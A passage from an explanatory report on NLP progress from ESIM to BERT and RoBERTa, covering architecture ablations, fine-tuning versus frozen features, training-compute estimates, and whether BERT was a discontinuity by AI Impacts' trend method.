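1. **Encode.** A BiLSTM processes each sentence, starting from GloVe vectors. Word i of the first sentence gets a vector āᵢ and word j of the second gets b̄ⱼ. Each has 600 numbers that reflect the surrounding words.
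2. **Align.** The network scores every pair of words, one from each sentence, and builds for each word a weighted average of the words in the other sentence:

   eᵢⱼ = āᵢ · b̄ⱼ

   ãᵢ = Σⱼ [exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)] b̄ⱼ

3. **Compare.** It joins each word's vector to its match, their difference and their product, which gives 2,400 numbers per word:

   mᵢ = [āᵢ; ãᵢ; āᵢ − ãᵢ; āᵢ ∗ ãᵢ]

4. **Compose.** A small layer compresses these numbers, and a second BiLSTM runs over them, so that each match can affect how the network treats its neighbours. The network then takes the average and the largest value of each number over each sentence, and a small classifier predicts the label.

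The decomposable attention network of Parikh and colleagues also aligns and compares words, but its basic form aligns plain GloVe vectors and ignores word order.

ESIM's 88.0% accuracy on SNLI depended on several parts of its architecture. Chen and colleagues changed one part at a time, and accuracy fell each time. Replacing the first BiLSTM with a layer that handles each word separately caused the largest drop, 1.7 points, and doing the same to the second BiLSTM caused the smallest, 0.7 points. Removing the difference and the product lowered accuracy by 1.0 points.

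Further specialisation gave smaller gains. A version of ESIM that follows each sentence's parse tree scored 87.8% alone, and averaging its predictions with ESIM's raised accuracy to 88.6%. Averaging ESIM's predictions with those of a version whose trees ignore grammar gave 88.2%, so grammar added 0.4 points. The parse-tree version took about 40 hours to train, compared with about six for ESIM.

### What moved inside BERT

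BERT takes both sentences as one sequence, so its attention encodes them and relates them to each other at the same time, as Devlin and colleagues point out. For a task with three labels, BERT-base needs 2,304 new weights on top of the pretrained model, compared with ESIM's 4.3 million (not counting word vectors).

Models still align the two sentences, but they now do so in the pretrained layers. Peters, Ruder and Smith showed this by encoding the sentences separately in a fine-tuned BERT. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 81.2% on SICK entailment and from 83.3% to 81.4% on MRPC, and the STS-B score fell from 88.1 to 86.8. Only the SICK similarity score rose, from 86.4 to 86.8. Fine-tuned ELMo lost much more when it had no added attention between the sentences.

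They also examined which of BERT's layers carried information about the labels after fine-tuning. On CoLA and SST-2, which use single sentences, that information rose sharply in the last layers. On MRPC, which uses sentence pairs, it increased gradually through the middle and last layers. Fine-tuning on pairs therefore seems to change much of the network, which may be why BERT needs so little task-specific architecture on top.

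### With GloVe vectors, how much did a specialised design add?

On SNLI, ESIM scored 88.0%, compared with 80.6% for a pair of LSTMs that encode each sentence separately. ESIM made 38% fewer errors, a slightly larger gap than in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

On SQuAD, whether task-specific architectures still helped depends on what counts as a plain model. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) started with a BiLSTM that encodes the paragraph without any information about the question, then added parts one at a time and measured F1 on the development set.

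| Network | F1 | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 58.2 | – |
| With two question features per word | 74.9 | 16.7 |
| With attention within the paragraph | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| With attention between question and paragraph | 77.5 | 1.3 |

The first question feature is 1 if the paragraph word also occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The second measures how similar the word is to the question's words and gives more weight to question words that are rare in the paragraph. With these features, the BiLSTM can retain the information relevant to the question instead of information for every possible question.

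The specialised design therefore scored 19.3 points above the plainest network, but only 2.6 above a BiLSTM with two extra inputs. With character features and a better search for the answer, that BiLSTM scored 77.1 on the test set, almost the same as BiDAF (77.3), and the version with attention scored 78.9. On NewsQA, the attention layers added only 0.4 points. The simpler network was also about twice as fast and used a quarter to half as much memory.

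Weissenborn and colleagues thought that most networks had learned a simple rule of choosing a phrase of the right type close to words from the question. For a question about when building took place at St. Kazimierz Church, the rule selects the dates next to the church's name. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers that they checked, and following it caused 35 of 55 mistakes. So even before contextual vectors, much of the complexity in SQuAD systems added little.

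### Frozen contextual vectors: a smaller gap, but not on every task

Task-specific architecture shrank most clearly in constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters and colleagues represented each possible phrase by the vectors of its first and last words, plus the product and difference of those vectors, much as ESIM compares a word with its match. A linear classifier then labelled each phrase independently, and a final step combined the labels into a valid tree.

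This simple linear parser scored 18.1 F1 with GloVe vectors and close to 80 with the best layer of each contextual model. A full neural parser scored 91.8 with GloVe and 93.9 with ELMo, so the gap between the two parsers shrank from about 74 points to 14. But the GloVe figure is an extreme case, because two fixed word vectors contain nothing about the words between them. Even with contextual vectors, the full parser made roughly 70% fewer errors than the linear one.

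Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, compared two specialised designs for dependency parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on. A transition-based parser builds the tree one action at a time, so an early mistake can affect later choices. A graph-based parser scores every possible link and then finds the best complete tree. The table gives the share of words with the correct link and label, averaged over 13 languages.

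| Input | Transition-based | Graph-based | Average gap within a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and characters | 80.5 | 81.8 | 1.3 |
| With ELMo added | 84.5 | 84.6 | 0.5 |
| With BERT added | 84.9 | 84.9 | 0.7 |

The transition-based parser gained more from both ELMo and BERT in every language. Kulmizev and colleagues attribute this to contextual vectors, which give each local decision information about the whole sentence. The equal averages with BERT make the two parsers look more alike than they were, because the transition-based parser led by 1.2 points in Finnish and trailed by 1.9 in Basque. The last column shows the gap regardless of which parser was ahead, and that gap was still about half as large as before.

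Results on sentence pairs fit the claim less well. In GLUE's baselines with a shared encoder, attention between the sentences raised the average score by 1.4 points with GloVe and by 2.3 with ELMo. With separate networks for each task, attention added almost nothing with either. ELMo's vectors for one sentence contain no information about the other, so a model still needs to compare the two even if the vectors improve.

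### Does fine-tuning remove the need for extra layers?

The best controlled test comes from Peters, Ruder and Smith, who used ELMo to find names in news text. They tried a small output layer, a conditional random field that scores a sentence's whole sequence of labels together, both alone and on top of a BiLSTM. The scores are development F1, averaged over five runs.

| ELMo's parameters | Small output layer | BiLSTM added | Effect of the BiLSTM |
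|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| Fine-tuned with gradual unfreezing | 95.5 | 95.2 | −0.3 |

In *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (2019), frozen ELMo needed a task-specific BiLSTM to match fine-tuned ELMo. The paper recommended adding many task parameters to a frozen model and as few as possible to a fine-tuned one. *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing*, a 2020 survey, also concluded that frozen features need a more complex task-specific network, so fine-tuning is more convenient for general use.

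Frozen BERT shows the same pattern. On the same task, Devlin and colleagues reached 96.1 F1 with frozen BERT-base, only 0.3 below fine-tuning. But they fed the frozen model's outputs through a new two-layer BiLSTM, whereas the fine-tuned model had only a classifier on top. The 96.1 came from joining the top four layers, while the last layer alone gave 94.9 and the word vectors in BERT's first layer gave 91.0. Devlin and colleagues did not report frozen BERT with only a classifier, so it isn't clear how much the BiLSTM contributed.

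Freezing the pretrained model lets researchers compute the features once and then run many experiments on them using little compute. It also helps with some tasks that don't fit easily into a Transformer encoder.

Adding an extra network to a fine-tuned Transformer helped when it supplied something the Transformer lacked. Devlin and colleagues put a BiLSTM on top of their left-to-right model, and it helped only on SQuAD, where it gave each word information about the words after it.

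### The case for building on top of BERT

Wang, Su and colleagues (2019), in *To Tune or Not To Tune? How About the Best of Both Worlds?*, argued that earlier comparisons had left out a third option. They put a complex network on top of BERT, trained only that network for a few passes over the data, and then fine-tuned everything together at a much lower learning rate. Training both parts together from the start can damage BERT's pretrained parameters if the learning rate is high, or leave the new network undertrained if it is low.

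Plain fine-tuned BERT reached 84.5% accuracy on a set of Quora question pairs. Adding BIMPM, a network designed to compare sentences, raised this to 89.0%, and a version of BIMPM with a Transformer inside reached 89.2%. On a name-finding task, a BiLSTM raised F1 from 85.6 to 92.5.

These gains probably reflect weak baselines. Devlin and colleagues reported 92.4 F1 on the same name-finding dataset for BERT-base with only a classifier, close to the 92.5 reached with the added BiLSTM. The Quora baseline looks low too. Frozen BERT with BIMPM beat plain fine-tuned BERT by 2.9 points there, whereas Peters, Ruder and Smith had found fine-tuning 2.3 to 6.7 points better than freezing on all three of their similarity tests.

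On a third task, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers into two classes, one added network lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and another raised it by 0.3. Wang, Su and colleagues also warned that complex networks on top of BERT could overfit badly on small datasets.

One of their results supports the view that BERT had made part of the specialised design redundant. Removing BIMPM's first BiLSTM, which puts each word in context, lowered the score by only 0.4 points when the model was built on fine-tuned BERT. Removing the same step from ESIM, which started from GloVe vectors, had lowered its score by 1.7 points. The tasks and networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

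Plain BERT did not get the best score on every task. In named-entity recognition, BERT-large scored 92.8 F1 on the test set, while CSE, an earlier system built around contextual vectors for labelling words, scored 93.1. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT with a simple span layer beat the best published specialised systems by more than eight points. Devlin and colleagues excluded entries that used BERT as a component, so this comparison doesn't show whether a more elaborate output layer would have helped.

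GPT's lead over its LSTM version showed that the pretrained network's architecture still mattered, as did the matched models of 2025. That architecture seems to matter less when a specialised network sits on top. When Peters and colleagues froze their language models and put ESIM on top, the Transformer no longer beat the LSTM on MultiNLI, though their models also differed from GPT's in size and training.

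## How much text and computation lay behind each step?

BERT trained on far less text than the word vectors it replaced. It used 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, while the largest set of GloVe vectors came from 840 billion tokens of web pages. But BERT-large took 10²⁰ arithmetic operations or a little more to train, compared with roughly 10¹⁵ for word2vec. Accuracy mostly rose with computation, though BERT improved on GPT by much more than one would expect from its extra computation.

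### Text, parameters and operations

An operation is one addition or multiplication. In the table, "est." marks figures estimated from published layer sizes, batch sizes and word counts. The parameter counts for ELMo and ULMFiT cover only their LSTM layers.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Size of the text | Passes | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 per word | Google News | about 100 billion words | – | 10¹⁵ per pass (est.) |
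| GloVe | 300 per word | Common Crawl web pages | 840 billion tokens | 1, to count word pairs | – |
| CoVe | 3.6 million (est.) | English–German translations | 7 million sentence pairs | – | 4 × 10¹⁵ per pass, encoder only (est.) |
| ELMo | 76 million | 1 Billion Word Benchmark | about 800 million words | 10 | 4 × 10¹⁸ (est.) |
| ULMFiT | 28 million (est.) | WikiText-103 | 103 million words | – | 2 × 10¹⁶ per pass (est.) |
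| GPT | 116 million (est.) | BooksCorpus | 800 million words | 100 | 8 × 10¹⁹ (OpenAI) |
| BERT-base | 110 million | BooksCorpus and Wikipedia | 3.3 billion words | 13–40 | 3–9 × 10¹⁹ (est.) |
| BERT-large | 340 million | BooksCorpus and Wikipedia | 3.3 billion words | 13–40 | 9–27 × 10¹⁹ (est.) |

The word2vec row describes the vectors Kim used, and the GloVe row describes those McCann and colleagues used. The CoVe estimate assumes 25 words per sentence.

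The figure for BERT is a range because its training schedule is ambiguous. Devlin and colleagues report a million steps of 256 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 40 passes through the text, but they cut the sequences to 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps. If those steps still had 256 sequences each, BERT processed 43 billion tokens instead of 131 billion and made about 13 passes.

### Working out the figure for GPT

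When a network processes a token, it multiplies nearly every weight by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Radford and colleagues don't state GPT's parameter count, but it follows from the layer sizes. A Transformer layer whose vectors have d numbers contains 4d² weights for attention. GPT's layers also have a small network that widens each vector to four times its length and narrows it again, which adds 8d². With d = 768 and about 40,000 entries in the vocabulary,

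12 layers × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million

40,000 × 768 ≈ 31 million

The total is about 116 million. A hundred passes through 800 million words make 80 billion words, and counting each word as one token gives

6 × 116 million × 80 billion ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

OpenAI instead estimated the computation from the hardware. It trained GPT for 30 days on eight graphics processors, each capable of 12 trillion operations a second, and assumed that they ran at 33% of that speed. This comes to 0.96 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so OpenAI's figure is 8.3 × 10¹⁹, 1.5 times the estimate from the formula. Some of the difference arises because GPT splits rarer words into several tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, the formula gives 7.2 × 10¹⁹.

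The GPT paper reports 100 passes over the training text, but Devlin and colleagues describe GPT's training as a million steps of 32,000 words, which is 40 passes. By the same calculation, the processors would have averaged 22% of their top speed over the month with 100 passes and 9% with 40. Both are possible, but 100 passes fits the hardware better.

If GPT did make 100 passes over its training text, it processed about as many words as BERT, whose text was four times as long. This may be why the left-to-right version of BERT that Devlin and colleagues trained on the longer text scored no higher than GPT on MultiNLI.

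The formula also works reasonably well for a later model, RoBERTa, which processed roughly 15 times as many full-length passages as BERT-large. It gives 4 × 10²¹ operations, about half the 8.5 × 10²¹ estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates computation either from a model's design and data or from its hardware and training time. Estimates of this kind seem to be reliable to within a factor of two or so when the training schedule is known.

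### Less text, more work on each word

Computation rose even as the amount of training text fell, because later types of model did far more work on each word. For each word it predicts, word2vec compares 300 numbers with the vectors of the right word and about five random ones, then adjusts them, which takes on the order of 10,000 operations. ELMo's LSTM layers need about 460 million operations per word, GPT about 700 million and BERT-large about 2 billion. BERT-large did nearly 200,000 times as much work per word as word2vec but trained on a thirtieth as much text.

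GloVe can use so much text because it processes the text only once, to count which words occur near each other. The computation needed to fit the vectors then depends much more on how many different word pairs occur than on how often they occur. GloVe's text was 6 to 20 times as long as all the text BERT processed, counting BERT's repeated passes.

Training BERT-large on a single pass through GloVe's text would have taken about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, at least six times as many as its actual training used. Nine months later, RoBERTa's training used enough computation for about five such passes.

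The computation required also limited the size of earlier models. Peters and colleagues based ELMo on a larger published language model but halved the sizes of its layers, partly to keep computation manageable for its users. The smaller model predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 39.7 against 30.0 for the larger one. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that many earlier approaches had trained relatively small models on a single graphics processor. It had trained GPT on one machine with eight, and saw "significant room for improvement" from more computation and data. Four months later, Google trained BERT-large on 64 of its own TPU chips. Epoch AI lists 1,024 processors for RoBERTa.

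Researchers also reused more pretrained parameters over time. For SST-2, Kim's network reused up to about 5 million word-vector weights, all in its first layer. Fine-tuning BERT-large reuses 340 million parameters and adds a few thousand. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT-large for four days, but they say anyone can reproduce each of their results from the finished model in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, which has four chips. Pretraining therefore used about 1,500 times as much chip time as the longest fine-tuning run.

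ULMFiT is an exception to the upward trend. It came out around the same time as GPT, but Howard and Ruder trained its language model on 103 million words, the shortest training text of any language model in the table. Even 100 passes through that text would have taken less computation than ELMo's training. That was enough text partly because ULMFiT then trained further on each task's own text.

### Does accuracy follow computation?

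*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which produced the first version of Epoch AI's database, treats computation as a measurable proxy for progress in machine learning. MultiNLI allows a small test of that idea because ELMo, GPT, BERT and RoBERTa all have scores on it. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in computation.

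| Step | Computation multiplied by | MultiNLI | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo (frozen, with ESIM) to GPT | 15–23 | 79.6 to 82.1 | 2.5 | about 2 |
| GPT to BERT-base | 0.3–1.6 | 82.1 to 84.6 | 2.5 | – |
| GPT to BERT-large | 1–5 | 82.1 to 86.7 | 4.6 | 7 or more |
| BERT-large to RoBERTa | 15–98 | 86.6 to 90.2 | 3.6 | 2–3 |

Accuracy rose with computation across ELMo, GPT, BERT-large and RoBERTa, but at very different rates. BERT-base is the clearest exception, scoring 2.5 points higher than GPT with about as much computation, and perhaps less. This supports the controlled comparisons, in which masked training accounted for much of BERT's lead. RoBERTa's gain was smaller than BERT-large's, though it used at least 15 times as much computation.

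Computation and score are even less closely related on SST-2. OpenAI's 2017 LSTM, trained on reviews, took a month on four graphics processors, while GPT took a month on eight. If the processors were equally fast and busy, the LSTM used half as much computation as GPT. It still scored 0.5 points higher, probably because its training text was more like the test sentences.

A shortage of computation also can't be the whole reason that researchers reused only word vectors for so long. Epoch AI estimates that training a neural language model from January 2013, the year of word2vec, took 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, not far below the estimate for ELMo five years later.

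Four models are too few to show how much computation matters. Every step also changed the training text and at least one other thing, such as the type of network, the pretraining task or the way of reusing the model. There are more of these changes than steps, so many explanations would fit the scores equally well. Anything else that improved between 2018 and 2019, such as researchers' experience with fine-tuning, could also explain some of the rise in accuracy.

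Errors in the estimates also matter. Epoch AI labels a record "Confident" if it expects the figure to be right within a factor of three, and "Likely" if within a factor of ten. A threefold error could erase the whole difference in computation between GPT and BERT-large, or triple it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* uses data on 123 systems, so errors in individual figures matter less there.

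### BERT at six sizes

Experiments that change only the size of one model avoid most of these problems. Devlin and colleagues trained six versions of BERT on the same text with the same procedure, and averaged the results of five fine-tuning runs for each. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the hidden words. Width is the length of the vector for each token, and attention heads are the patterns of attention that each layer computes in parallel.

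| Layers | Width | Heads | Parameters | Perplexity | MultiNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 45 million (est.) | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 66 million (est.) | 5.24 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 90.7 |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 66 million (est.) | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 12 | 110 million | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 182 million (est.) | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
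| 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 340 million | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Every larger model predicted hidden words better and scored higher on all three tests. MultiNLI accuracy rose 8.7 points from the smallest model to the largest, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Going from three layers to six added 4.0 points and removed 18% of the errors, while going from 12 wide layers to 24 added 0.9 points and removed 6%.

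The number of attention heads also affected scores. The two six-layer models have the same number of weights and need about the same computation, but the one with 12 heads scored 1.3 points higher on MultiNLI, as much as BERT gained from widening its vectors from 768 numbers to 1,024.

The bigger network raised accuracy by 8.0 points even on MRPC, where it might be expected to overfit because there are only 3,600 training examples. Devlin and colleagues found it "perhaps surprising" that enlarging models that were already large by earlier standards helped so much. The largest Transformer they had found in earlier work had 235 million parameters. They suggested that a very large model can help on small tasks if it has been pretrained enough and if fine-tuning adds few new weights.

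Enlarging a model had helped less in earlier work with frozen features. When Peters and colleagues doubled ELMo's LSTM layers, raising their weights from 76 to 151 million, its MultiNLI score rose only 0.5 points. Among the BERT models, going from 85 to 151 million weights in the Transformer layers raised the MultiNLI score by 1.3 points. Devlin and colleagues credited the difference to fine-tuning, though the models also differ in network type and training text.

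At BERT's size, doubling the number of layers added 0.9 points on MultiNLI, and doubling the training steps from 500,000 to a million added almost one point. Both gains work out to about three points for every tenfold increase in computation. BERT-large used at most about five times as much computation as GPT, so at this rate the extra computation would account for roughly two points of its 4.6-point lead.

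### More text or more training?

CoVe's gains grew with the amount of translated text. For RoBERTa, however, training for five times as many steps raised the MultiNLI score three times as much as using ten times as much text did. Once a model has a few billion words, it seems to benefit more from further training than from new text, at least on MultiNLI.

The rate of improvement looks similar in recent models. In the 2025 experiments by Weller and colleagues, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 85.4% for the original BERT-base. The newer model was trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and used roughly 20 to 60 times as much computation as BERT-base. That is again two to three points per tenfold increase in computation, although the newer model also had a better design.

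## By which measures was it a jump, and by which a staircase?

A jump is one step much larger than its neighbours, and a staircase is a series of steps of similar size. Up to October 2018, BERT-large made the largest single gain in points on GLUE, MultiNLI and RACE, while earlier systems made the largest on SST-2, SNLI, SQuAD and SWAG. BERT was less than a year ahead of the earlier trend on every test with enough dated scores to estimate one.

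### The "ImageNet moment" and its critics

Sebastian Ruder, who created ULMFiT with Jeremy Howard, made the best-known case for a jump in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*. ImageNet is a large set of labelled pictures. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won ImageNet's annual labelling contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon reused networks trained on ImageNet for other vision tasks. Ruder thought ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT signalled a similar "watershed moment" for language. Before BERT appeared, he predicted that this "step change" would lead practitioners to replace pretrained word vectors with pretrained language models within a year.

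Ruder's case rests partly on two figures in different units. Citing Kim, he put the gain from word vectors at two to three percentage points, and he said new methods such as ELMo improved on the previous best by "10-20%" in many cases. The second figure must be a relative error reduction, because ELMo gained only 0.7 to 4.7 points on its six tasks. By that measure, word vectors removed 5–37% of the errors in Kim's experiments. Kim's gains in percentage points were also larger than Ruder reported, averaging 4.2 across seven tests.

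But Ruder was also describing a change of method, from pretraining a network's first layer to pretraining all of it. That change did happen in 2018, regardless of how much scores rose.

According to Manning's textbook chapter *Transfer learning with pretrained language models*, 2018 is often called "an inflection point". Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) argue in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that benchmark improvements usually follow a trend, except for "rare transformative work" such as BERT.

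One argument that progress was continuous rests on dates. Ruder's *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* traces pretrained word vectors to a 2008 paper by Collobert and Weston and says that such ideas spread widely only years later. In the November 2019 talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman credited a single "recent surge of progress" to six models, from ELMo to Google's T5.

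Progress in language modelling also fits a steady trend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 3.4 in the 14 months between CoVe and BERT. This is weak evidence about 2018, though, because a single fitted rate averages over any sudden change.

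### Each step's share of the gap on GLUE

On GLUE, the gap between the simplest baseline and the human estimate of 87.1 is 28.2 points.

| System | GLUE | Points gained | Fewer errors | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| BiLSTM with GloVe | 63.9 | 5.0 | 12% | 18% |
| Shared BiLSTM with attention and ELMo | 70.0 | 6.1 | 17% | 22% |
| GPT | 72.8 | 2.8 | 9% | 10% |
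| BERT-large | 80.5 | 7.7 | 28% | 27% |

BERT-large's step is the largest by every measure, but in points it is only 1.3 times the ELMo network's. The ratio is the same when the steps are expressed as shares of the gap, because each is divided by the same 28.2 points. Dividing each step by the gap that remained just before it would raise BERT's share to 54%.

The table doesn't isolate the gains from transfer learning. Its first two systems use the same GloVe vectors, so the 5.0 points between them come from the BiLSTM and its training. GLUE also has no baseline with random word vectors, so the table doesn't show how much pretrained word vectors helped.

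The size of each step also depends on how many systems the table includes. Wang and colleagues tested several others, including skip-thought (61.3), GenSen, a frozen sentence encoder trained on several tasks at once (66.2), and the shared BiLSTM with ELMo but no attention (67.7). With these added, no step before BERT exceeds 2.8 points, and BERT's 7.7-point step looks like a jump. But BERT-base belongs in the list too, and on the BERT paper's version of the average, it divides BERT-large's 7.0-point lead over GPT into steps of 4.5 and 2.5.

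*Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, an online discussion, suggests that progress looks smoother on popular benchmarks because researchers competing for the best score publish many small improvements. This fits MultiNLI, where three specialised networks scored within 0.6 points of one another before GPT. SWAG was too new when BERT appeared for anyone to have published scores between those of its first baselines and GPT.

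### The largest step on each test

The next table covers single models through BERT-large. The last column shows BERT-large's gain divided by the total rise since the first score in each record.

| Test | Largest gain in points | Largest cut in errors | BERT-large's gain | BERT-large's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Kim's network, 2014: 2.7 | BERT-large: 25% | 1.7 | 18% |
| SNLI | Word-by-word attention, 2015: 5.9 | Word-by-word attention: 26% | 0.9 | 7% |
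| MultiNLI | BERT-large: 4.6 | BERT-large: 26% | 4.6 | 32% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | BiDAF over logistic regression, 2016: 26.3 | BiDAF: 54% | 6.0 | 15% |
| RACE | BERT-large: 13.0 | BERT-large: 32% | 13.0 | 47% |
| SWAG | GPT: 18.8 | GPT: 46% | 8.3 | 25% |

The SQuAD row compares BERT with the published ELMo network. Against the best single model on the leaderboard, BERT gained only 1.3 points.

BERT's share of the total improvement tends to be larger on newer tests, whose records began when attention and pretrained word vectors were already common. Using only these tests makes 2018 look more like a jump.

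### Years of progress at the earlier rate

None of these measures takes account of time. AI Impacts, a group that studied past technologies to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is, developed one that does. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as the years of progress a step represents at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed:

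discontinuity = (new score − last record) / earlier rate − years since the last record

For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, was rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800 because of a new invention. The 200 extra units represent 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judges that the point clearly departs from an established trend. The method needs at least two earlier points to set the rate.

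The MultiNLI record rose from 72.3% in April 2017 to GPT's 82.1% in June 2018, an average of 0.7 points a month. BERT-large added another 4.6 points four months later. That gain would have taken 6.6 months at the earlier rate, so BERT-large was 2.6 months ahead of the trend.

GPT was also ahead of its trend on MultiNLI. The record had risen by 7.0 points in the year to April 2018. At that rate, GPT's further 2.8 points would have taken 4.8 months, but they came in two. That put GPT 2.8 months ahead of trend, about as far ahead as BERT. RoBERTa then added 3.6 points on the development set over nine months, half the 7.2 that the trend up to BERT would predict.

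The answer changes with the choice of trend, and AI Impacts leaves that choice to the researcher's judgement.

| Earlier trend on MultiNLI | How far ahead BERT-large was |
|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 2.6 months |
| Same dates, starting from ESIM's better score of 76.3% | 7.1 months |
| January to June 2018 | 3.0 months |
| April to June 2018 | 0.7 months behind |
| April 2017 to June 2018, using the logarithm of the error rate | 5.5 months |
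| April 2017 to June 2018, using 1 / error rate | 9.7 months |
| January to April 2018, leaving out GPT | 3.2 years |

The last row shows the effect of leaving out GPT. Specialised networks had gained only half a point in three months, and a history that goes straight from them to BERT credits BERT with GPT's progress as well. Omissions also matter on SST-2. BERT-large was at most about three months ahead of the trend from 2013 to the sparse LSTM of December 2017, but if the two LSTMs trained on reviews are left out, the trend from CoVe to GPT puts BERT-large 2.7 years ahead.

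Even so, none of these figures comes near ten years, and none could have on MultiNLI, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and scores were rising by eight points a year. On the 14-month trend, even a perfect score in October 2018 would have been only 1.8 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* applied the method to 37 technological trends, many of them chosen because the group suspected a discontinuity, and found ten large, robust discontinuities.

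By this measure, even AlexNet, the original "ImageNet moment", was not a substantial discontinuity. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every entry in the 2010 and 2011 contests mislabelled at least 25% of the images, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. That put AlexNet three years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate, four years ahead using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. The same three calculations put BERT 2.6, 5.5 and 9.7 months ahead on MultiNLI, so AlexNet's lead was 7 to 14 times as large. But the trend before AlexNet covers only two contests, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous".

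### Fourteen months on a yearly chart

The ImageNet contest also produced results only once a year, which can make several steps look like one. CoVe, ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT all appeared within about 14 months, so a yearly chart shows most of their gains as a single rise.

On SNLI, the best single-model score at the end of each year from 2015 to 2018 was 86.1%, 88.0%, 88.1% and 90.8%. It rose 2.7 points in 2018, after rising only 0.1 in 2017. Compared with a trend that continues at the 2017 rate, the 2018 score was 26 years ahead. Compared with a trend that starts in 2015 and rises 1 point a year, it was only 1.7 years ahead. Month by month, the 2018 rise was made up of several gains of 1.2 points or less. BERT-large's gain was 0.9 points, which put it between zero and six months ahead of the trend, depending on where the trend starts.

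The 26-year figure depends on the 0.1-point gap between ESIM and CoVe, which is about ten test pairs. If CoVe had got ten more pairs wrong, the 2017 rate would have been zero and the discontinuity infinite. Few researchers would deliberately choose such a short, flat trend, but someone working from a yearly table with few entries could end up with one.

One contributor to an online debate, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* (2021), rejects the trendline approach and criticises AI Impacts by name. The contributor describes progress as "stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves that rise quickly and then level off, so progress stops unless someone finds the next method. The example given is Go, where programs built only on an older search technique stagnated and never approached the best human players. A trendline through scores does not explain why the next method appeared.

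SNLI and SST-2 partly support the sigmoid account. Accuracy on SNLI barely moved between September 2016 and August 2017. On SST-2, the best networks in which only the word vectors were pretrained scored between 89.4% and 89.7%. Progress resumed when researchers pretrained more of the network. But the sigmoid account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, and with so few scores, almost any rise can be divided into S-curves.

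### Credit depends on the order

The gains from separate experiments can't be added together, because each experiment starts from a different network. On SST-5, McCann and colleagues' network scored 48.6% with random word vectors. GloVe added 4.9 points and CoVe another 1.0, and ELMo added 3.3 to a different network. Adding all three gains to 48.6% gives 57.8%, but the network with ELMo scored 54.7%. ELMo replaced CoVe in that network, so some of its gain overlaps with CoVe's.

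The credit each component receives also depends on the order in which components are added. The GLUE baselines are unusually useful for checking this because Wang and colleagues tested every combination of three changes to a BiLSTM with GloVe. Together, the three changes raise the average score from 63.9 to 70.0.

| Change | Points when added first | Points when added last | Average over all six orders |
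|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo in place of GloVe | 2.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Attention between sentences | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| One encoder shared by all tasks | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The total gain is 6.1 points. The individual gains sum to 2.8 points if each change is measured when added first, and to 10.2 if each is measured when added last, because the changes work better together and the last one added gets credit for the combination. Averaging each change's gain over all the orders, known in game theory as the Shapley value, attributes 54% of the rise to ELMo.

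BERT came last in the 2013–2018 history, so it may have benefited in the same way. In the matched models of 2025, masked training accounted for 54% or 63% of the gap, depending on the order. Nobody has run such a grid for the whole period. A grid of five components, such as pretrained word vectors, deeper pretrained layers, fine-tuning, the Transformer and masked training, would need 32 versions of the network for each task, although some combinations make no sense.

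### Which steps are larger than chance?

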